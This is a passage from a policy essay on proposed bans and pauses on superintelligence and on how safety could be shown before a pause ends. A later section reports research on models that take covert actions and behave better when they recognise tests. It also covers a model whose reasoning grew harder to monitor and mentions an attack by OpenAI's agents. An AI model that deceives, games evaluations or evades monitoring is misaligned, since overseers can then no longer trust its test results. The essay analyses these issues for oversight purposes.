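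A legislature can repeal a "permanent" ban, as it can any of its own laws. In Britain, a simple majority in Parliament could end the ban. In the United States, both houses of Congress would have to vote for repeal, and the president would have to sign it or two-thirds of each house would have to override a veto. Repeal would not require evidence of safety. A law without an exit condition can therefore stay in force after the safety problem is completely solved, or be repealed after an election in which hardly anyone discussed it. A worldwide treaty would make repeal harder, because a government that wanted to resume development would also have to leave the treaty or persuade its partners to change it.

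The American bill's terms matter only if it passes. When the sponsors unveiled it, the Los Angeles Times said it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that could not agree even on much weaker rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that it was still in committee in November. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before early January 2027, though a reintroduced bill should have somewhat better prospects under the new Democratic majorities. Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, wants the ban and the pause at the top of the party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

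Donald Trump could still veto the bill. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He appeared to be using the word as a grander name for AI in general, but he also rejected reining AI in. Congress would be unlikely to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each house.

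### Halts that end when a government has acted

The Sanders–Casar bill would also pause advanced AI, and its pause has an exit condition. It would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard, and the head of the new department would adjust that threshold every year. The 10²⁵ figure is ten times the ceiling in the treaty draft, so a new model comparable to DeepSeek-R1 would exceed the treaty's limit but not be covered by the American pause.

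During the pause, nobody could train or modify a system above the threshold, or deploy one that was not already public. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Developers would then need federal authorisation to work on such systems and approval before deploying each one. The ban on superintelligence would remain in force after the pause ended.

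This condition is institutional because it depends on what officials have done. Most regulated industries benefit when their regulator is short of money and staff, but AI companies would have a strong reason to want this one to open quickly. They would also have a reason to lobby for weak rules, since the pause would end once the rules existed, whether or not they were any good. The "fully staffed" requirement could also make the pause last too long. According to HK01, the president would appoint the head of the department. A president who liked the pause could leave posts empty, and Congress could keep them empty by refusing to fund them.

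Sanders had already proposed a more demanding institutional condition in March 2026, when he introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. The term covers sites used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or server racks that use a great deal of power. Companies could still train models in their existing data centres, so the moratorium would slow the race to superintelligence without prohibiting anyone from building it.

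The moratorium would last until Congress had enacted one or more laws that met a list of requirements, and at least one of those laws expressly ended it. The laws would have to require the federal government to approve AI products before release, to ensure they were safe and effective and did not threaten "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres would have to create union jobs without raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and nearby communities would need the power to reject them.

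If the bill contained only the list, the moratorium would end automatically as soon as suitable laws existed. But people could disagree about whether a law *ensures* that no data centre worsens climate change. A company could decide that Congress had done enough, start building, and ask a court to agree. The bill prevents this by also requiring Congress to expressly end the moratorium. Construction would remain illegal until Congress voted to allow it, however good the new laws were.

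The moratorium would end only if Congress passed everything on the bill's list and also expressly terminated the moratorium. If the bill required only an express termination, Congress could end the moratorium with a single sentence and do nothing about jobs or safety. With both requirements, people who want more data centres have to find votes for the whole list as well as for ending the moratorium. Those votes may have to come from different legislators, since a senator who likes the labour rules may be happy for the moratorium to continue, while one who wants more data centres may oppose the labour rules.

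The list could not bind a later Congress. With enough votes and the president's signature, legislators could repeal the moratorium and allow construction to resume without doing anything Sanders had asked for. The list creates political pressure, because defenders of the moratorium can cite exactly what Congress promised to do first. The termination clause has a stronger legal effect. It prevents an agency, a court or a company from ending the moratorium, so opponents would have to pass a new law, which is slow.

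The clause has the merit of making clear who decides. S. 4214 gives the decision to Congress, while the petition leaves that question open. But Congress would not have to judge whether AI was safe, because Sanders quotes the petition's two conditions in the bill's findings without adopting them. Even if researchers learned to control superintelligence, the moratorium would continue until Congress passed the other measures on the list, such as those on electricity costs. Once Congress passed the whole list, construction could resume even if nobody knew how to control a superintelligent system, and the country would be relying on federal reviewers to catch a dangerous product before its release.

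To put pressure on other countries, Sanders's bill would also ban exports of computer hardware for AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those on his list. The ban would start the day the bill became law, so foreign governments would have to meet this standard before Congress had passed its own versions of those laws. A country that met it could import the hardware even if American construction was still on hold.

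### What happens if nobody acts

In all these proposals, the halt continues if nobody acts. S. 4214 and the British draft set no backstop date, when a halt would lapse unless renewed, and the published summaries of the Sanders–Casar bill don't mention one. Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts as long as the problem does. If a legislature were deadlocked or had turned to other matters, any of these halts would stay in place, whatever researchers had discovered since.

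ControlAI's British draft puts a time limit on one power. A minister could order a developer to stop a particular activity if its AI system was becoming dangerous, even if the developer had broken no law. Each order could last no more than six months, and to renew it the minister would have to review the danger again and give Parliament written reasons. The draft never requires a similar justification for continuing the ban on the whole field. There is some logic to this difference, since a minister could issue an order alone, while Parliament would have debated the ban. Still, the limit on orders shows that drafters who want a lasting halt can require regular reviews of the evidence.

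Only the petition and the treaty draft make the end of the halt depend on safety, and neither is before a legislature. None of the bills that legislators have introduced contains Yampolskiy's exit condition. They rely on institutional conditions or have no provision for ending the halt. This may be partly because institutional conditions are easier to write. A judge can find out whether a department has issued its rules, but would struggle to determine whether anyone had solved alignment.

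| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the halt | Who would decide | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | At the earliest, scientific consensus on safety and control, with strong public support | Nobody named | Safety and public consent |
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | New training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Adequate protection against the risks, above all a solution to alignment | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Safety |
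| Sanders–Casar bill: ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Only repeal | Congress and the president | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | Training or modifying systems above 10²⁵ operations, and deploying unreleased ones | A fully staffed federal department with safety rules in place | The department, and whoever staffs and funds it | Institutional |
| S. 4214 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Laws that meet the whole list, one of which expressly ends the moratorium | Congress and the president | Institutional |
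| British draft by ControlAI | Development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, and automated AI research | Only repeal | Parliament | None |

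## Which safety capabilities would have to be shown

A law based on Yampolskiy's exit condition would have to specify what people must be able to do. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked him whether that was possible, since "safe" and "good" are vague words. Yampolskiy answered with a toolbox of five capabilities: explaining everything about a system's design and workings, predicting its intermediate steps as well as its final goal, controlling it, verifying it, and communicating with it unambiguously. He does not claim the list is complete. He mentions a survey of about 50 impossibility results that may matter for AI safety, and says there are too few researchers to check them all. When Yampolskiy and a co-author described the toolbox in the magazine Nautilus, they named only explaining, predicting and verifying.

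He did not tell Fridman how well people would have to do each of these things. Every item has a weak version, which developers might manage fairly soon, and a strong version, which they may never manage. One way to separate them is this:

| Capability | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | People can identify the main causes of a decision | People can fully understand a completely accurate account of every decision |
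| Predicting | People can forecast the outcome and rule out certain actions | People can forecast every step |
| Controlling | The system stops when an authorised person tells it to | The system safely does what people mean for as long as it exists |
| Verifying | A checker confirms that fixed code has one stated property | A proof covers all relevant behaviour in new surroundings and stays valid however the system changes itself |
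| Communicating | The system asks when an instruction has two meanings and the difference matters | No instruction or reply ever has a second meaning |

### Explaining and predicting

A full explanation has to be both accurate and understandable. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) calls an AI unexplainable if no explanation of certain decisions can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. His example is a lender whose neural network considers a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred, with the network's weights, would be accurate but not very useful. Mentioning only the top two would be easy to follow but would leave out the other 98, which also contributed and without which the decision might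 have been different.

Yampolskiy compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information. There are fewer short descriptions than long ones, so some long ones cannot be shortened without loss. An AI could avoid the problem by making only decisions it can explain, but he objects that its decisions would then be worse, which might affect safety. A regulator might still accept some loss of performance, and a law could require developers to accept it.

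Researchers could demonstrate the weak version by using an explanation to predict what happens when they change something inside the system. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment of roughly this kind. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a technique for finding the internal representations that a model is ready to put into words, which Anthropic collectively calls the J-space. Once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

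That is good evidence that the J-space helps cause the model's reasoning. But Anthropic also found that the J-space plays no part in most of what the model does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts. The result explains an important part of one model, though far from everything about its design and workings.

Predicting an AI system could mean predicting its specific actions or only what it will try to achieve. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take, even when they know its final goal. Deep Blue's developers correctly predicted that the chess computer would try to win, although they could not predict its moves.

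Yampolskiy offers a proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence. Anyone who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof is convincing for an unaided person who wants to know every step, but less so for someone with tools, who might run a copy of the system in a sealed simulation and see what it did, provided that the copy could not tell that it was in a simulation. Yampolskiy also accepts that people can make better-than-random forecasts and can often predict an overall result without the details, much as they can predict a common physical process without following each atom.

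Knowing what a system will never do would often be enough for safety. Before giving a system unfamiliar tasks, researchers could record which kinds of action they expect from it and which they rule out, then count how often they were wrong. It is discouraging that OpenAI could not foresee new abilities from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

### Controlling, verifying and communicating

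Control can mean several things. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under **explicit** control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under **implicit** control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under **aligned** control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
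- Under **delegated** control, it does not wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it thinks the exercise would help.

He told Fridman that it does not matter which form of control people choose, as long as they can achieve it. The choice would matter to a regulator, because a car that drove its owner to the gym uninvited would pass a test for one form of control and fail a test for another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* makes a reasonable choice. It counts a failure of implicit or aligned control as loss of control, and excludes explicit and delegated control because both have serious problems.

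In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy asks how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence, which is a harder problem than the one he described on Fridman's podcast. People who control an AI can give it malicious orders, and if it refuses them, people are no longer in control. A developer with a perfectly obedient system would therefore meet the condition he gave Fridman but not the one in the paper. A condition for ending the pause needs to specify whether safety includes preventing misuse, which Scher and colleagues also left unclear.

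Assessors could test control by interrupting a system during tasks it has strong reason to finish, changing its goals, and checking that it complies even when it could avoid doing so. They would also need to know why it complied. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that sealed environments, off switches and tripwires would contain a superintelligence only temporarily at best, and that it would have to be designed not to want to cause harm. Developers have not reliably met even the weaker standard of external control, as the attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 showed.

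Verification means checking that a claim about a system is correct. In mathematics, a verifier checks a proof step by step from its axioms, as Yampolskiy explains in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). A verifier for AI would have to confirm that a system behaves safely in environments its designers did not know about. Programmers can completely verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, but a system that rewrites itself is much harder to verify. Yampolskiy would ideally want each new generation of such a system to produce a proof of its own safety for outsiders to check.

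The person or program that checks a proof may also make mistakes, so each checker needs another checker, without end. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. More checking raises confidence, but never to 100 percent. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, presents this as a theorem and adds that any AI supervisor strong enough to notice another AI's violations is too complex for people to certify. Results of this type rule out a checking method that works for every possible program, but engineers could still try to build only the kinds of program that they can check.

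Anthropic's Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is an encouraging recent example, if it holds. A fairly simple program can check each line, however capable the system that wrote it. But the hypothesis is a precise statement about numbers, whereas "This system will not harm anyone" becomes precise only once someone has defined harm and described the world in which the system will act. Yampolskiy asked Fridman how he could prove anything about the physical world when he cannot even tell whether another person is happy or sad.

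The last item in the toolbox, unambiguous communication, is partly an answer to such vagueness. *Impossibility of Unambiguous Communication as a Source of Failure in AI Systems* (Howe and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines an expression as ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation. For example, "Eliminate the target with a bomb" could be an order to use a bomb or to eliminate someone who is carrying one.

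In one model, a conversation is a sequence of utterances, each of which may introduce an ambiguity or clear one up. If a clear conversation has a probability β of staying clear at each utterance, the chance that it stays clear for *n* utterances is βⁿ. With β at 99 percent, that chance is about 37 percent after 100 utterances, and an endless conversation is certain to become ambiguous eventually.

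People can clear up an ambiguity by asking, so safety depends on how often a system acts on the wrong meaning before anyone has asked. Assessors could measure this by giving it ambiguous instructions whose meanings have very different consequences. Eliminating ambiguity entirely may not even be desirable. *Ambiguity Can Compensate for Semantic Differences in Human-AI Communication* reports that, in computer models, a moderately ambiguous code can help two parties understand each other when they use words differently.

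### A safety case, a guarantee or a number

Instead of listing capabilities, a law could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Safety cases have a long history in other fields, and people now write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers start a safety case when they begin developing a system and keep it up to date until the system is decommissioned. The case must include a description of the system and its surroundings, a list of ways the system could cause harm, and evidence that the engineers have dealt with each one.

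A safety case applies only to the uses and settings it covers. That matters little for a lift, which stays in its shaft, but a lot for a superintelligent system that people could use almost anywhere and that might change its surroundings. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) also concluded that a safety argument about a well-understood system can rest on direct measurements, while one about a poorly understood system may have to rest on structural and theoretical reasoning. They had tried out a method for judging such arguments on two examples, a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code and the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that superintelligence would kill everyone.

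A mathematical guarantee would be more demanding. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Bengio, Russell and others, proposes an approach with three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what must or must not happen; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. For an AI that runs a waterworks, the model might describe the pumps and the chemistry, and the specification might set a maximum level of chlorine. The verifier would then have to prove that the AI never issues a command that would raise chlorine above that level.

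The guarantee would not prove that the model is right. If the model left out burst pipes, the proof would not cover what the AI does when a pipe bursts. The proposal therefore calls for a model that includes all potential future effects relevant to the specification and errs on the side of caution where feasible. That would be a lot of work for a waterworks, and for a superintelligence it would mean modelling how billions of people might react to it, and perhaps inventions nobody has made yet.

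The guarantee would not prove that the specification is right. The proposal ranks specifications from none at all to one that captures everything people might want in every context. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy called the work "wonderful research" but said that it would not permanently solve the problem, because people would also have to verify the hardware, the channel they use to communicate with the system, and every aspect of the world model.

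Two papers suggest that the approach is still at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems learned models of their surroundings with a measurable error, but presents verifiable models as a vision for the next generation of agents. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) draws on 163 works and concludes that a model that predicts accurately may still be unsafe to rely on. Mistakes can also enter through the system's observations, memory, evaluation of plans, or later updates.

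A legislator might find it simplest to set a numerical ceiling on the probability of catastrophe and let developers show by any method that they are below it. Regulators would need a definition of catastrophe, a time period and a credible estimate of the probability. The estimate is the hard part, because they cannot get it by observing the system in operation. To be 95 percent confident that the yearly probability of failure is below 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 years of operation without a failure. Running 3,000 copies for one year would not be a good substitute, since all the copies could share a flaw that shows up only later.

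The estimate would therefore have to come from theory or expert judgement. A limit on the risk from each system would also be too high if there were many systems. If a hundred systems each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be about 9.5 percent.

### How high to set the bar

Two people could agree on all five of Yampolskiy's capabilities and still disagree about whether the pause should ever end, because they might demand different levels of certainty. Yampolskiy's answer to Fridman was "a hundred percent indefinitely". Scientific American put the case for near-perfect safety to Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety. He replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, only "good enough" or "not good enough", and that the right standard depends on how the technology develops.

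Simple arithmetic helps explain Yampolskiy's position. If a system has the same probability *r* of causing an irreversible catastrophe each year, independent of other years, the chance of avoiding one for *T* years is (1 − *r*)^*T*. The figures below illustrate the formula and are not estimates of the risk from any real system.

| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
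|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% |

With a constant extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would probably be gone after a thousand years. With any constant yearly risk above zero, the chance of survival falls towards zero over time, so if "indefinitely" means forever, only a risk of zero is good enough.

Permanent survival does not strictly require perfect safety in any given year if the yearly risk falls fast enough instead of staying constant. If the risk began at 0.1 percent and halved every ten years, as people learned more or built better safeguards, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 98 percent. But the risk could also grow as the system became more powerful, so it is not safe to assume that it would fall or even stay constant.

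The meaning of a safety percentage also matters. Yampolskiy told Fridman that formal proofs might provide 99.9 percent but never 100. If that means people are 99.9 percent sure that a proof is correct, and a correct proof would rule out catastrophe forever, the total risk is 0.1 percent, however many years pass. If it means the system has a 0.1 percent chance of failing every year, the risk builds up as in the table. A law that required "99.9 percent safety" without defining it could allow either.

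Yampolskiy's own example uses a much shorter unit, the single decision. He imagines a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ in total. If each could independently destroy humanity, a 90 percent chance of survival would require a failure rate of about one in 3 × 10¹⁹. Hardly any of them would be that dangerous, though, and engineers could put extra checks on those that were. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his argument as numbered premises and includes the claim that permanent safety requires the most complex software ever made to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. That seems too strong, because airliners fly safely with imperfect software. Most of the faults are harmless, and other parts of the aircraft can compensate for many of the rest.

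Regulators in aviation and nuclear power accept some risk. American and European rules for large airliners require any failure that would destroy the aircraft to have a probability of at most roughly one in a billion per flight hour. For a machine running continuously, this would be about one in 114,000 per year, close to the bottom row of the table. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. A standard at the level of aviation would still be demanding. Barrett and colleagues stress that reaching it from everyday reliability takes a "massive increase in rigour and evidence".

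Yampolskiy's best reply is that a mistake with superintelligence could not be undone, whereas aviation became safe partly through accidents that each killed a limited number of people. This is a strong reason to set a much lower risk ceiling than the one for reactors, but it does not establish that the ceiling has to be zero. A ceiling of one in 100,000 a year would mean a very long pause, while a ceiling of zero would amount to a permanent ban, because no finite amount of evidence could show that the risk is zero.

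### Tests that become targets

AI companies would design their systems and paperwork to pass whatever test ended a pause. A test can lose its value this way, as when teachers prepare pupils for an exam and the pupils' marks rise faster than their knowledge. Barrett and colleagues think something similar may be happening to safety cases. A good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Now people write them under time pressure and with the help of AI, which can produce a coherent document that nobody really understands.

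Explanations are especially vulnerable to manipulation. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor a false explanation to the mental capacity of the person who asked for it. A developer who kept training a system until its explanations satisfied the examiners might unintentionally train it to tailor false explanations to them.

Assessors could respond by keeping some tests secret, changing them often and forbidding developers to train on them. Barrett and colleagues would also examine the people who decide whether to use a system. The decision-maker would state in writing what they do and don't understand, and assessors would test whether they could reason about the safety argument, explain it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The researchers designed these tests but have not tried them on anyone. Companies could also coach their executives for this examination,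 but an executive coached until they could find and repair weak points in a safety argument would have gained much of the understanding being tested.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

Yampolskiy worries that explaining a system also makes it easier to improve. If researchers could convert a model's weights into readable code, they or the model itself could redesign it deliberately instead of relying on training to adjust it gradually. The J-space experiments suggest the same problem, since a researcher who knows which part of a model supports its higher-order reasoning could monitor that part for signs of danger or try to make it work better.

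Fridman replied that if people could read a system's workings, they could also correct it more effectively. Both may be right, and which effect is larger probably depends on what developers are allowed to do with the discovery. Without a pause, a company can use it immediately in the next model. With a cap on training, the company can use it to study existing models but cannot legally build a much larger one. The cap would not remove the danger, because it becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Regulators might therefore have to keep some results secret, which would make those results harder for outside scientists to check.

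### An exit condition written out

A full exit condition has to specify the class of system, the property it must have, the threshold, the evidence and the assessor. Here is one possible version, with the words most open to dispute in italics:

> A superintelligent system is an AI system that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A developer may build and operate one once an International Assessment Board has found that authorised people will be able to stop, correct and retrain it at any time, including after it has changed itself. The Board must also find that all permitted systems together have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing more than a billion people or permanently depriving humanity of control over its future. The developer must submit a safety case and a machine-checked proof that the design meets the control requirement within a published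 model of the world. It must also submit the results of less capable systems of the same design on tests it did not know in advance. At least four-fifths of the Board must agree, and no member may have a financial interest in the decision.

Some of these disputes are ordinary legal ones. Courts are used to judging financial interests, and a regulator could settle "greatly" and "essentially all" by publishing a list of tasks and margins. "At any time" is harder to settle, because a system controlling an aircraft in flight should probably not stop the moment someone tells it to, but every exception gives the system a reason it could use to refuse.

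"Control over its future" is harder still. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes a passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because of competition or because they trust the systems' judgement. They might keep the legal power to overrule the systems but never use it. Members of the Board would disagree about whether that was a loss of control or a free choice.

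The Board could reach the number only by judgement, although it looks like the most precise part of the condition. The developer applies before the superintelligent system exists, so the test results have to come from weaker systems. If Scher and colleagues are right that the hardest alignment problems appear only at higher levels of capability, a weaker system might pass every test and its successor might still be dangerous. The Board would have to decide whether two systems of very different ability have "the same design", and a developer and a critic could disagree about that even with the same blueprints in front of them.

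## How a demonstration could be checked, and who would decide

The Board in that example would have to approve a superintelligent system before anybody had built one. Every capability-based pause has this problem, because the evidence must concern a system that nobody may build until someone accepts the evidence. Drug regulators avoid it because a company can lawfully make a new drug and try it on a few volunteers long before it may sell the drug. A government could also avoid the problem by banning only the release of superintelligence, but most of the proposals ban development because a system able to escape human control might do so from inside the laboratory.

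### Evidence about a system that nobody has built

Researchers could study the systems they are allowed to build and extrapolate to more capable ones. They might train models of four sizes below the legal ceiling, use the three smallest to predict how the largest will react when someone corrects it, and then test the prediction. A long record of accurate predictions would be good evidence that they understood how behaviour changes with capability. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues also allows them to study larger models that already exist.

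Extrapolation fails if behaviour changes above the ceiling. It might, because a weak system whose goals conflict with human control gains nothing by resisting if it would lose. Good behaviour in a weak system may therefore mean that its developers trained it well, or only that it is too weak to resist successfully. The difference would show in a system strong enough to succeed, but testing such a system would be dangerous.

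A proof, by contrast, does not require anyone to run the system. If developers could write down a design and prove that any machine built to it will stop when told to, a checker could confirm the proof before construction began. But nobody specifies the weights of today's models, which do not exist until training is over. Developers would have to prove the claim for every set of weights that training might produce, because if they waited for the final weights, they would already have built the system. A proof therefore probably requires a different kind of AI, one whose parts people specify themselves.

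Engineers could more realistically prove something about a system's surroundings, for example that a switch always cuts the power to a data centre. That proof would hold whatever the model's weights were, but it would not establish that anyone would know when to use the switch.

The remaining option is to build the system in stages under supervision. The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks something like this is unavoidable. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from November 2025, he argued that people can find out whether superintelligence is safe only by building it, or at least big parts of it, and studying it in a constrained setting. A government might license one isolated laboratory to build slightly more capable systems one at a time. Inspectors would decide after each system whether the laboratory could continue. Ball's opponent, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, mentioned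 a precedent in biology, where researchers may handle the most dangerous pathogens only in special facilities and with prior approval.

Small steps keep each extrapolation short, but the last step is still to build a superintelligent system before anyone knows that it is safe, and a sealed environment would probably hold it only for a while. A step that seemed small could also turn out to be large, as OpenAI found when new abilities appeared that perplexity had not predicted. Ball has a political worry, that if only a sanctioned group may do the research, that group has a monopoly, perhaps "a global governmental cartel of some kind".

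An assessor would probably combine these methods, using proofs about the enclosure, tests inside it and extrapolation only as far as the next stage. That would be much better than using any one of them alone, but the law would have to exempt the licensed laboratory from the pause. ControlAI's British draft would make it a crime to recklessly risk the development of superintelligence, which would put the laboratory's staff in serious legal danger.

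### Whether anyone can trust the tests

Apart from proofs, all of this evidence comes from watching how a system behaves, and a system may behave differently when watched. The clearest experiment on this is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, then counted covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. In one model, o3, the rate fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

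Some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests, and the researchers could not rule this out. After training, the models remarked more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers made a model less convinced of this, it took more covert actions.

Later models have not made the assessor's work easier. Astra, for example, often recognised its safety tests. This is not evidence of bad intentions, since a well-behaved system might recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. But an assessor who sees only good behaviour cannot tell whether it came from such a system or from one that behaves well only when it knows it is being tested.

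In 2025 the researchers knew what the models had noticed because it appeared in the models' written reasoning. Many models reason in text before they answer, and overseers can read that text for signs of deception. This check works only while the text reflects what drives the decision. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. A regulator that used readable reasoning as part of its evidence would have been losing that evidence as the systems became more capable.

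### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much damage this does. The numbers here are an illustration and describe no real system. Suppose that assessors think a design has a 20 percent chance of being safe, and that safe systems pass their test 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that unsafe systems pass 10 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such designs, 200 are safe, of which 190 pass, and 800 are unsafe, of which 80 pass. A design that passes is therefore safe in 190 cases out of 270:

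P(safe | pass) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 70%

If unsafe systems can often recognise the test, more of them will pass. With a 40 percent pass rate, 320 unsafe designs get through instead of 80, and a pass raises the assessors' confidence that a design is safe to only about 37 percent.

| How often unsafe systems pass | Confidence in safety after a pass | Confidence in safety after a failure |
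|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1% |
| 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones, so the test is worthless. In the middle row, a pass has lost most of its value as evidence of safety, but a failure is still nearly conclusive evidence that a system is unsafe. Tests that a model can sometimes recognise are therefore much more useful for justifying a continued pause than for justifying an end to one.

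Even 70 percent is far below any standard proposed for superintelligence. For a single test to raise the assessors' confidence from 20 percent to 99.9 percent, only about one unsafe system in 4,200 could pass it. Four independent tests would also be enough if one unsafe system in ten passed each, although nearly a fifth of safe systems would fail at least one. But tests are not independent if the same skill helps a system pass all of them. A system that recognises the first test will probably recognise the others, in which case passing all four is little more evidence of safety than passing one.

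The 10 or 40 percent is an estimate. To measure it, assessors need unsafe systems whose faults they already know about, so they can count how many they miss. Researchers can make such systems by deliberately training faults into weaker models. It is another extrapolation to assume that faults arising by accident in a much stronger model would be as easy to catch.

The result also depends heavily on how likely a person thought the design was to be safe before the test. After the more reliable test, someone who started at 1 percent would be at about 9 percent, while someone who started at 80 percent would be at 97 percent. They would still disagree, even though they had seen the same evidence, agreed about the quality of the test and made no arithmetic mistakes. Under the 2025 petition, that disagreement would keep the pause in place.

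### Measuring scientific consensus

One way to find out whether scientists agree is to survey them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a large survey of AI researchers. In 2023 the group invited people who had published at six leading venues, up from two in an earlier round, and 15 percent replied. AI Impacts considers the method much stronger than is typical for surveys of AI researchers, and mentions another whose response rate was 4 percent. These standards are reasonable for a survey that informs people, but they would be alarming for one that could end a pause, because replies from the other 85 percent could change the result. A company that wanted to resume could encourage its staff to answer, and a campaign group that opposed resuming could do the same.

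Researchers who publish at those venues have shown that they are good at making AI work, but not that they can forecast what a superintelligent system would do or judge a claim to control one. An electorate of only safety researchers would know more about control, but many people enter that field because they are worried about AI, and many of the best informed work for the companies applying for permission. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would remove much of the practical knowledge.

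A poll of the general public suggests that defining experts by their knowledge of AI's abilities might give the opposite answer to defining them by occupation. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the survey, which the Future of Life Institute released with its petition. Everyone surveyed took a 16-item quiz on what AI can already do. Of the high scorers, 72 percent opposed developing superhuman AI or wanted proof of control first, compared with 49 percent of the low scorers. But people who worked in AI or machine learning were the group most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52 percent. The two results come from different questions, and the group of AI workers was probably small.

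A rule also needs a required share of experts and a maximum acceptable risk. In the 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, most respondents, but fewer than two-thirds, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 percent. If "consensus" meant a simple majority and "safely" meant a risk below 10 percent, those answers would come close to meeting the petition's scientific condition without any demonstration. They would not if consensus required a four-fifths majority. Hardly any signatories can have meant 10 percent, but the petition's wording allows it.

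Small differences in wording can change what experts appear to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts, first reported one result as the probability that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. Critics pointed out that the question had been about something else, and the institute corrected its report, as a comment under its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, records. It now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of the panel will say in 2030 that events most resemble the rapid scenario. This is a prediction about colleagues' opinions rather than about AI, and a decision about a pause could depend on that difference.

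A standing scientific panel would avoid some of these faults. Its members could question the developer and spend months on the same evidence, including confidential material that a survey respondent would never see. They could also publish their reasons and dissents. The United Nations already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, though it advises governments and does not license anything. The main weakness of such a panel is that governments choose the members. If each country expected the panel to decide whether its companies could build superintelligence, it would nominate people whose answer it already knew.

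### What the polls measured

The petition's other condition is strong public support, and a poll by Bryson Gillette is its backers' main evidence of what the public wants now. The firm interviewed 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The pollsters defined superhuman AI for respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also gave examples of what such systems might do, and noted that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. They asked respondents to rate reasons for and against building it, and to say how developers should proceed.

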